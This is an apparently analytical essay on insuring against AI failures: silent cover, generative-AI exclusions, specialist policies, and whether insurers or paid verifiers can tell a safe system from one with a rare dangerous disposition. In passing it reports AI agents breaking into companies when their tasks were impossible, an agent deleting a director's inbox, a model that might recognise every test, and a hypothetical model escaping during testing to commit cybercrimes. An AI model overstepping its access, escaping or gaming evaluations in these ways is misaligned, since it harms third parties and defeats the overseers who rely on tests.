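Nuclear insurance is his best example of success. A 1981 study of premiums calculated that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while an American government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums may include an extra charge for uncertainty, though, so the insurers could have been right partly because they were cautious. Insurers also limit how much they will cover, and that maximum has hardly grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

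Cyber insurers also coped with some large shocks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 led to about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, less than they usually aim for. Trout concludes that they priced the overall risk well, but not necessarily each customer's risk. Their policies also contained many exclusions and caps for catastrophes, and an insurer that caps its losses can make money without knowing how likely the worst events are.

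Insurers fared better in the COVID-19 pandemic if they had considered the dangers it brought. Life insurers had models of epidemics and came through fairly well. Business interruption insurers hadn't expected long lockdowns, and courts ruled against some that thought their policies excluded pandemics. Cyber insurers were hurt by a rise in attacks as criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home.

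Before September 11, 2001, American commercial insurance policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks surprised insurers and caused $32.5 billion of insured losses. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and the cost of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. In several countries, governments now share terrorism losses with insurers, as they do for nuclear accidents.

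Trout infers that insurers handle known unknowns competently but fail to anticipate unknown unknowns, though governments do no better. Four cases can't prove this, especially since Trout classified them after knowing the outcomes. The distinction is still useful for AI. An agent that breaks into a real company because its task is impossible was an unknown unknown at the start of 2026. Insurers can now ask about it, test for it and charge for it. Trout suggests requiring insurers to search for new threats, as American terrorism insurance law does, so that they find more of them before losses occur.

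### Charging for uncertainty

Insurers tend to charge more when they don't know how likely a loss is. In surveys published in 1993 as *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers to price hypothetical risks. They wanted considerably higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when experts agreed on it. Although no money was at stake, the result fits what Trout expects for AI. He thinks insurers that agree to cover catastrophes may charge more than 10% of the policy limit a year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. If insurers expect to pay out half of their premiums, a 10% price implies a 1 in 20 chance of a total loss each year, ten times B's chance.

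Suppose half the experts put an untested system's yearly chance of a $1 billion loss at 1 in 2,000, and the other half at 1 in 50. The average expected loss is $10.25 million, so the premium with a 50% loading would be $15.4 million. An insurer that dislikes ambiguity might charge $30 million, as though the pessimists were right.

This extra charge can be useful if developers are able to reduce it by providing evidence. A developer that showed its chance of failure was no worse than B's 1 in 200 would pay $7.5 million, so it would gain from any test programme that provided that evidence for less than $22.5 million a year. The charge would then penalise secrecy and neglected testing, much like Weil's surcharge for unclear evidence.

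The charge does less good when no available evidence would satisfy the insurer, perhaps because the model recognises every test. A's and B's developers would then each pay $30 million, and B would keep its $2 million advantage. Trout argues that crude prices still help by making companies do less of a risky activity. But they can also stop worthwhile activity. If A creates $20 million of value and $0.5 million of expected harm a year, a $30 million premium would push a product off the market that makes society $19.5 million a year better off.

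If insurance is voluntary, a developer with few assets will often drop its cover when premiums are high, because it has little to lose by going without. Competition among insurers for customers and data could also push premiums too low.

An insurer could quote its charge for uncertainty in two parts, one for tests the developer hasn't done and one for dangers nobody can yet test for. The developer would know how much each test could save it, and a regulator could see how much of the premium came from uncertainty the developer couldn't reduce.

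## The insurance now sold for AI failures

Most of the insurance that would pay for an AI failure today comes from policies written without AI in mind. Some insurers are rewriting those policies to exclude AI, and fewer sell policies designed to cover it. Insurers rarely charge a customer more for running System B than for running System A.

### Cover that nobody priced

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have paid for AI losses under these policies, and under professional liability and cyber policies, because the wording did not exclude them.

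Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover of this kind. Most of it is in cyber, general liability, technology errors and company directors' policies, Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. He adds that some in the industry think the warnings are overstated, since the lead author's employer sells specialist AI insurance. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re reached a similar view in February 2026. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that Lockton Re found general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks.

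Insurers often don't know which customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that underwriters collect little data on customers' AI use. An insurer that doesn't know whether a customer uses AI can't tell whether the customer uses A or B, so it charges the same price either way.

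Silent cover can push a careful company towards B. An uninsured company with $1 billion of assets would choose A, because it would lose everything in a failure. If its existing policies silently cover the first $600 million, at a premium that ignores AI, it stands to lose only $400 million, and choosing A saves it an average of $1.8 million a year. That is less than the $2 million it gives up, so it switches to B.

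Customers also can't be sure that silent cover will pay. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring about $25 million. Rosanes expects insurers and customers to argue over whether a loss like that belongs under crime or cyber cover, and whether the employee made the transfer voluntarily. After the Hugging Face break-in, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for losses that an AI agent causes.

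Many companies assume that their existing insurance covers AI failures, so they have little reason to buy a policy that prices the risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, describes a survey of 600 people in six countries who make or influence insurance decisions. More than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI.

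### Writing AI out

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use as the basis for their policies. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and "advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower form excludes only advertising injury, and another excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

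ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition includes almost any agent built on a language model. It may not include Lyons's example of a dangerous AI system, a badly calibrated camera system that lets a whole run of defective goods leave a factory. A system that only accepts or rejects parts doesn't obviously create content, so that loss might still fall under silent cover.

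The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally could lose cover for a later claim on that job. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed an even broader exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under this wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because a victim's lawyer alleges that AI played a part.

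CSIS cites a report in The Information that state insurance regulators approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damage. More than 60 insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, have filed for exclusions in 2026.

It is less clear how many insurers use the exclusions. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. One form filed in all 50 places would produce 50 records, so about 47 nationwide filings could account for all 2,369. A filing in force also only allows an insurer to attach the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed for.

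Some insurers have gone further, though. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, puts the number of general liability policies with the exclusion in the thousands. The Trades Coverage count is probably too low because it leaves out insurers that don't need state approval for their wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects the other insurers to follow soon (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

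A customer can also lose cover even if the policy has no clause labelled as an AI exclusion. According to the law firm Fenwick, the ways insurers have narrowed their policies include revised definitions and new application questions. Other insurers cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's limit.

Verisk confirmed on July 10 that ISO planned to draft further exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for this summer's break-ins. Insurers were already withdrawing coverage, although CSIS treats the plan as part of the market's response to the break-ins.

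An exclusion treats A and B alike, but it puts the customer's own money at risk again. The $1 billion company in the earlier example would go back to choosing A. A company with $200 million would choose B with or without the exclusion, but with it, the company's victims would lose whatever the insurer might have paid.

### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018. The customer and the insurer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the AI system misses it, even if nobody has sued the customer. Munich Re's experts examine the system, and its measured error rate helps set the premium. Among the specialist products that Jia and colleagues describe, aiSure is the only one whose price they link to a test result.

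The test measures a system's error rate, which is the wrong measure for a rare failure. Suppose A and B both get 2% of ordinary jobs wrong, and B also causes a $1 billion loss once in 200 million jobs. B makes about four million ordinary errors for every disaster, so its measured error rate would be indistinguishable from A's, and an insurer would charge both about the same premium.

Armilla AI designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. The policies cover legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, for example by inventing facts, as well as some regulatory violations. The limit is $25 million per customer, so if B's failure counted as underperformance, the insurers would pay 2.5% of the loss.

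Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for companies that use generative AI, with help from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT. The claims-made policy pays when somebody sues the customer. Testudo also tracks American lawsuits over generative AI. In a Gallagher study of that data, patent claims made up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and privacy and similar personal claims 10.2%, according to Carrier Management (2026). A premium based on those lawsuits would reflect the disputes that AI already causes often and would provide almost no information about rare failures.

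CFC, a British specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Since October 2024, AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policy that pays for poisoned training data, use of material without permission and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a business that relies on ChatGPT can't use it. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC is piloting cover for AI output that infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation.

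These products make clear whether the insurer must pay, which silent cover leaves open. They don't by themselves make System B more expensive than System A. Beazley, another insurer at Lloyd's, now asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before covering them. Good answers probably mean fewer mistakes, but a well-run company can use System B without knowing it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, has the best chance of setting premiums that reflect a rare disposition, because it certifies AI agents as well as insuring them. Auditors can test an agent in strange situations, which an insurer can't do with a lawsuit database. AIUC writes up to $50 million of cover per customer. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares the company's standard, AIUC-1, to SOC 2, a security certificate that start-ups use to reassure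 business customers.

But a certificate is usually a pass or a fail, and A and B might both pass.

Deployers also buy most of these policies, and they would struggle to recover the cost of a failure from the model's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer spending $2 million a year would recover at most $2 million of a $1 billion loss from OpenAI.

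### What a $50 million limit does

CSIS finds that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. With limits that low, even a perfect test would have little effect. If the insurer pays the first $50 million of a $1 billion failure, its expected payment is $0.25 million a year for B and $0.025 million for A. The $0.225 million difference is about a ninth of the $2 million that B earns.

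The table shows how the gap grows with the limit, assuming the insurer can tell A from B. All figures are in millions of dollars, and all except the limit are annual.

| Policy limit | Expected payment, A | Expected payment, B | Difference | Difference in premium with a 50% loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| 444 | 0.22 | 2.22 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
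| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

With a 50% loading, the premium alone outweighs B's advantage once the limit reaches about $296 million. That is six times the largest specialist limit, though close to the $300 million in coverage that OpenAI reportedly arranged.

Low limits also give an insurer less reason to look for B's disposition. An insurer that mistook B for A would lose an average of $225,000 a year on that customer, so it wouldn't spend more than that to tell them apart, even though the mistake costs society $4.5 million a year in expected harm.

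Ordinary mistakes matter much more to the insurer. If the same customer's system makes 100 a year, each costing $20,000, the insurer pays $2 million a year. That is eight times the expected annual cost of B's rare disaster under a $50 million limit, so a sensible underwriter would spend most of the inspection on ordinary mistakes.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates its data, standards and monitoring. For rare failures, limits that high would matter more than the number of policies sold. Sales forecasts vary enormously. Deloitte expects a global AI insurance market of $4.7 billion by 2032, while Kvist predicts $500 billion for AI agents alone by 2030.

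### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers need | What Jia and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge unless somebody validates the system |
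| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | Bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Misinformation or fines can make incidents very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers don't know far more than insurers | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how customers manage them |
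| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and stays affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers may refuse to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased output may conflict with them |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

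Jia and colleagues judge that generative AI violates three criteria for insurability under traditional insurance models: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS counts five more criteria as under strain and one as satisfied. Jia and colleagues call their assessment subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion.

CSIS illustrates the problem with average losses by listing AI cases that range from 812 Canadian dollars for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content, but the copyright settlement was not about false answers, and Arup lost its $25 million to criminals who committed fraud. The range would narrow somewhat if insurers priced each kind of loss separately.

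A disposition that an AI rarely expresses does badly on a different criterion, loss frequency. Jia and colleagues expect loss frequency to become manageable as claims accumulate. They are probably right about chatbots that misstate a refund policy, but claims will not accumulate for a failure that happens once in 200 years.

### Was withdrawal the right response?

Insurers have a reasonable case for excluding what they can't price. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Insurers can't easily price cover for a system that behaves differently from one run to the next and leaves few records, especially when American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 137% in one year.

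One model can also fail many customers at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims. An insurer that underestimates such a loss might be unable to pay its other customers. Insurers also point out that they excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies before a separate cyber market developed.

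Another argument for exclusions is that silent cover competes with priced cover. A company that believes it already has AI insurance at no extra charge won't pay AIUC to certify its agents, but it has a reason to once that cover is excluded.

Critics reply that most customers then find no cover to buy. CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", meaning that they refuse AI risks when they could accept them on condition that customers take precautions. Trades Coverage found no state-approved standalone policy that would restore the cover contractors lose through the exclusions. Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Her company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI.

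CSIS also fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. But Kenneally observes that most companies haven't noticed the change, and a company that doesn't know it has lost cover won't use less AI or choose a safer system because of that.

Demand for replacement cover is also weaker than a survey by Jia and colleagues suggests. More than two thirds of the companies surveyed said they would pay at least 10% more for cover that included generative AI, but the researchers treat this result with caution. An extra 10% on a $500,000 insurance bill is $50,000, which would buy $500,000 to $830,000 of catastrophe cover at the 6% to 10% of the sum insured that Trout expects insurers to charge.

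The critics are right that a blanket exclusion doesn't reward customers for choosing A. Insurers could keep the exclusion as a default and offer to remove it for a price that depends on test results. ISO's forms are optional, so an insurer could attach one to every policy and sell the cover back for $37,500 a year to a customer that showed it was running A, and for $375,000 to everyone else. These premiums assume a $50 million limit and a 50% loading. Even at the higher premium, a customer running B would still be much better off financially.

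## Whether insurers make their customers safer

An insurer that charges more to cover a riskier AI system gives customers a reason to choose a safer one. But it also covers most of the cost of a failure, which makes customers less worried about choosing the riskier system. Supporters of AI insurance expect the effect of pricing to be stronger. They also hope that insurers will act as private regulators by inspecting developers, setting conditions and refusing to cover careless ones. Scholars have debated this idea for years, mostly in relation to cars, factories and pollution, and a few have measured what insurers achieved.

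### The theory and its critics

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can be better placed than government inspectors or courts to regulate safety, which requires knowing how people behave and which precautions are worth their cost. Inspectors often check only a small sample of what companies do, and their pay doesn't depend on results. Courts learn only what the two sides tell them. Insurers have large databases of past losses, and they lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut its premium and take customers from its rivals. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which insurers influence their customers, including pricing, contract terms, safety advice, research and dealings with public regulators.

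In 2022 Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that insurers mostly offset the carelessness that insurance causes. Suppose that companies would cause 100 accidents a year without insurance, and 130 with it if insurers did nothing to make them more careful. If inspections reduce the number to 110, insurers have prevented 20 accidents, but there are still 10 more than there would have been without insurance.

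Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition can make investing in safety unprofitable for an insurer. Suppose an insurer fully covers a developer that runs B, and spends $3 million on research that shows how to remove B's disposition. The developer retrains its model halfway through the year, which saves the insurer $2.25 million in expected claims. A rival that spent nothing on research then offers the developer cover at A's price. The first insurer loses $0.75 million, even though its research saves society $4.5 million a year.

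Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers may want long-term risks to stay high, because nobody buys insurance against a danger that has gone away. With a 50% loading, an insurer collects $2.5 million a year above expected claims from a customer running B, but only $0.25 million from one running A. An insurer with no competitors and customers who couldn't leave would therefore earn more if all of them ran B.

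A single insurer for a whole industry would keep the benefit of its own research, but it would have no rival to stop it from tolerating risk. The limited evidence favours concentration. Trout cites research showing that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses, and finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, whose customers own the insurer and so profit from having fewer accidents. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

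### When there is something to correct

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where something has already distorted the customer's choices. A developer's choices may be distorted because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, its founders are overconfident, or it hopes for a government rescue. An insurer can then improve those choices, but its efforts must outweigh the carelessness that its own cover encourages.

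Two developers from the section on companies that can't pay show both outcomes. Full cover at a single price made the developer with $600 million switch from A to B, and full cover with separate prices made the developer with $200 million switch from B to A.

Trout then sorts accidents by who suffers and how large the loss is. Market pressure already discourages harm to customers to some extent, but not harm to strangers. Trout finds that greater liability has sometimes had little or no effect on product safety, so insurers can add little there. He therefore expects insurers to do the most good with sudden, rare failures that cost more than $100 million and harm third parties. Writing in late 2025, he gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The break-ins that came to light the following summer were milder versions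 of this.

The distinction between customers and strangers is less useful for a rarely expressed disposition. One of Trout's examples of harm to customers is an AI coding agent that puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The platform's owner chose the agent but could see the danger no better than a stranger could. Trout accepts that makers take too little care when buyers can't see how safe a product is, so insurers may be able to help in such cases too.

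He gives two reasons to think that insurers take more care when losses are large. An insurer can enter a market for small losses cheaply, wait for claims and adjust its prices, but waiting could ruin it if the first claim is enormous. Insurers also told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. The largest specialist AI policies have limits of only $50 million.

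### A fair test with fuel tanks

The industries people cite as evidence differ in how often losses occur, and a loss that is rare for one customer may be common for its insurer.

| What insurers cover | For one customer | Across all customers |
|---|---|---|
| Underground fuel tanks | Rare, and can ruin a small business | Thousands of leaks a year |
| Steam boilers and electrical fires | Rare and sometimes deadly | Enough accidents to study |
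| Anaesthesia | Rare and sometimes deadly | Enough claims to show patterns |
| Injuries at work | Common in a large firm, mostly small | Very many |
| Lawsuits against company directors | Rare and expensive | Many |
| Everyday industrial pollution | Frequent and mostly small | Very many |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly moderate, occasionally huge | Many, and sometimes all at once |
| System B | $1 billion once in 200 years | One every two years among 100 developers |

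Fuel tanks provide the strongest evidence. From the late 1980s, American law required owners of underground tanks to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Many owners ran small filling stations, and a bad leak could easily cost more than the business would ever earn. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds to pay for leaks. An owner typically paid $100 a year for each tank, however old or rusty it was, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost.

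By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After Michigan's change, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the states that kept their funds. Michigan had more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which avoided roughly $400 million in cleanup costs at an average of $125,000 per leak.

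The private insurers achieved this largely by charging more for dangerous tanks. In 2004 one of them, Zurich, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, the same tenfold difference as between B and A. A double-walled tank that couldn't corrode cost about $3,000 more than a basic steel one, but it saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting later savings at 5% a year. Owners therefore closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked. Zurich also raised the premium by 10% to 20% after a leak, which gave owners a continuing reason to be careful.

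Researchers often struggle to tell whether insurers make customers careful or careful people choose certain insurers. Yin and colleagues largely avoided that problem, because state funds were so cheap that nearly every owner used one where it existed. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but inspectors examined the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and the penalty for concealing a leak was $11,000 a day. Because only Michigan changed its policy, something else about the state could have contributed to the improvement, but its tanks were older than its neighbours', which makes other explanations less likely.

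The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show that insured owners were safer than uninsured ones would have been, though in theory they could be. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther explain in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that fines do too little to deter small tank owners, who can escape them by going bankrupt. This is one of the distortions Trout thinks insurance can correct.

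Michigan's tank insurance shows that a tenfold difference in premiums can make people replace dangerous equipment, but not that insurers could work out such prices for AI. A tank's age and material are easy to check, and the United States has about 6,300 new leaks a year. Actuaries want 1,082 claims before they fully trust a claims record. Tank leaks would supply that many in about two months, while insurers covering 100 developers with B would wait more than 2,000 years.

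### Inspectors, laboratories and shared records

Boilers are closer to System B, since an explosion was rare for any one owner and could kill bystanders. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection regimes behind boiler safety, and adds that aviation insurers have long insisted on airworthy aircraft and qualified pilots. The history is encouraging, but it lacks a comparison like Michigan's, and better steel and stricter laws also made boilers safer. Inspectors could also find a corroded plate before a boiler burst, and AI testers would need to know what similar warning signs to look for.

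Electricity was a new and poorly understood danger when Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in 1894. Fire insurers backed the laboratory because they would have to pay if it approved something that burned a building down. They funded the work together, so no insurer had to worry about rivals copying research it had paid for alone.

Car insurers did something similar when they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. The institute rated how well cars protected people in crashes and lobbied for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who work for or run an AI insurance company, claim in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. But part of that fall came before 1959, and roads, medicine and traffic laws also improved. Another study that Trout cites, by Alma Cohen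 and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), found strong evidence that car insurance itself makes drivers less careful.

Anaesthesia is a better example for rare failures. An anaesthetist might see one unexplained death in a career and learn nothing general from it. In the Closed Claims Project, anaesthetists looked for recurring causes in insurers' files on closed malpractice cases from many hospitals. Trout and colleagues say the project helped reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get. New monitoring equipment reached operating theatres in the same period, so the project can't be credited with the whole reduction.

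The project worked by explaining how patients came to harm, which didn't require pricing each doctor's risk accurately. AI insurers could do the same before they have enough claims to calculate premiums. They would need to study near misses, however, because the medical files covered only injuries that had already happened, and collecting similar files on AI would mean waiting for billion-dollar failures.

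Work injuries are the clearest case of frequent, mostly small losses. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how American states made employers liable for these injuries in the 1910s, regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. This history supports clear liability, but those insurers could learn from thousands of accidents every year, and rare AI failures would give them far fewer.

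### Where insurers did little

Insurance for company directors and officers pays when shareholders or others sue them over how they ran the company. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied this market in 2006 and, according to Trout, showed that insurers often fail to take measures that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing. These lawsuits are rare for any one company and can be very expensive, so the finding counts against the view that large losses make insurers vigilant.

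Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against employees' discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid lawsuits and did less to make workplaces fairer. The insurer saves the same money whether an employer stops discriminating or only stops getting sued.

Research on pollution liability insurance in China is discouraging too. One study that Trout cites found that insured firms became less careful about pollution, and another found at best a weak improvement. Trout notes that these studies mainly concern frequent, minor pollution, whereas insurance seems to help with oil spills and leaking tanks. The pattern fits his theory, but he calls his review of the empirical research cursory, and much of the supporting evidence comes from the fuel tank study.

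### What cyber insurance taught

Cyber insurance is the most relevant precedent because its insurers also cover fast-changing software and fear that one failure could affect thousands of customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that, in more than two decades, cyber insurance has done little to make customers safer.

Cyber insurers started with little information, since companies rarely had to disclose attacks other than breaches of personal data. They relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, for example, without the insurer learning that the system was badly set up. Insurers that asked for better evidence risked annoying brokers and losing customers to rivals that asked fewer questions.

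Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Under the same method, A and B would pay nearly the same premium. If the premium were 0.5% of revenue, B would pay just $10,000 a year more, because its revenue is $2 million higher.

Insurers also failed to learn much from attacks. The lawyers they supplied after an incident sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case a victim used the record in court. This lowered insurers' legal costs but left them unsure which safeguards worked. They did not foresee the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums in response.

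Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of this to happen again with AI agents and chatbots, though not with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and common enough to count. They think insurers would understand cyberattacks much better today if governments had made companies report them 20 years ago.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on a few compulsory controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. He expects AI to be easier to test than a nuclear plant was, because a tester can attack a live AI system cheaply. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. Even among insurers of the largest and most complex risks, only about 5% paid out more than they collected in 2015–2017.

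Scanning is a real improvement, although a scanner finds only weaknesses that somebody has already described. Insurers' profits are weak evidence of safety, because after the ransomware surge insurers could have restored them by raising premiums even if every customer had remained as easy to attack as before.

Trout's strongest reply is that even a crude premium makes companies do less of a risky activity, which gives B fewer chances to fail. But it gives companies no reason to replace B with A, so Schwarcz and Wolff's objection still holds for which system companies choose, though not for how widely they use it.

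The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety, and says that only the law can fix this. Rules that force companies to disclose incidents make it harder to hide evidence, and strict liability removes much of the reason to hide it. He also welcomes the reporting requirements in California's SB 53.

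### Auditors whom developers pay

Several recent American proposals would have private auditors check AI developers, though the auditors would bear none of the losses from AI failures. Under the usual plan, the government sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than officials do and can update their standards faster.

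Weil describes four versions. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected certified developers from tort claims. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. Connecticut went furthest with a law this spring that sets up a multi-year pilot. The state may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them.

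Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop for a generous rating. Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from a developer that runs B, and would lose a licence worth $50 million if B caused a disaster. With a 1 in 200 chance of disaster each year, passing B earns the verifier $1 million a year against an average loss of $250,000. Refusing would be the better financial choice only if the licence were worth more than $200 million.

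Defenders of the plan answer that the government can take away the licence of any verifier that grades too easily. In the example, even a 2% chance each year of officials catching the lenient verifier, including the chance of a disaster, would bring the average cost of passing B up to the fee. But to recognise that the verifier had passed a dangerous system, officials would have to tell A from B themselves. Weil argues that a government able to do that reliably would have much less need for private verifiers.

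Defenders also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which people still trust even though manufacturers now pay it. Weil replies that it earned its reputation while insurers were paying for its mistakes. He thinks payment by manufacturers works now because appliance buyers want a strict tester, while the people a rogue AI system attacks have no say in which verifier its developer hires.

A liability shield makes lenient verification more harmful to society. Suppose a developer is strictly liable for any harm it causes and can pay for all of it. If verifiers pass both systems and a certificate removes all liability, the certificate saves the developer $5 million a year if it runs B but only $0.5 million if it runs A. A developer running B therefore has more to gain from finding a lenient verifier. A developer that had chosen A for fear of liability would switch to B, since switching would now cost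 it nothing.

Connecticut's partial protection is safer. If a certificate cut the developer's expected liability by half, choosing A would still save it $2.25 million a year, a little more than the $2 million it gives up. If the cut exceeded about 55%, the developer would choose B. The effect of Connecticut's law on safety may therefore depend on how much weight the state's judges give a certificate, which nobody knows yet.

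Weil would replace the verifier with an insurer that must pay if it is wrong. That insurer would have no reason to be knowingly lenient, but with today's $50 million coverage limits it would have little reason to investigate. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would lose an average of $4.25 million a year if it charged A's price for B, so it would have good reason to pay for serious tests.

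Weil admits that extreme catastrophes are unlikely to affect premiums. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose at most 1% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, so it has no more at stake in losses above $10 billion than a paid auditor does. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

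He also argues that insurers would be easier for the government to supervise, because officials would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. This is mostly right, but to check that an insurer could pay, officials would have to know whether many of its customers could fail at once.

Insurance and independent evaluation could work together. Weil suggests that insurers hire independent evaluators, so an evaluator that passed dangerous systems would cost its own client, the insurer, money. He thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to make insurance compulsory.

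## Warranties and performance bonds

The private verifiers that several American bills rely on would lose little money if they approved a dangerous system. A developer can offer stronger assurance by staking its own money on how its system behaves. It can give a warranty, a promise to pay the buyer if the product fails in a stated way. It can also post a performance bond, which is money that the developer forfeits, or that a guarantor promises to pay, if the developer fails to perform a stated duty.

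### Why sellers offer warranties

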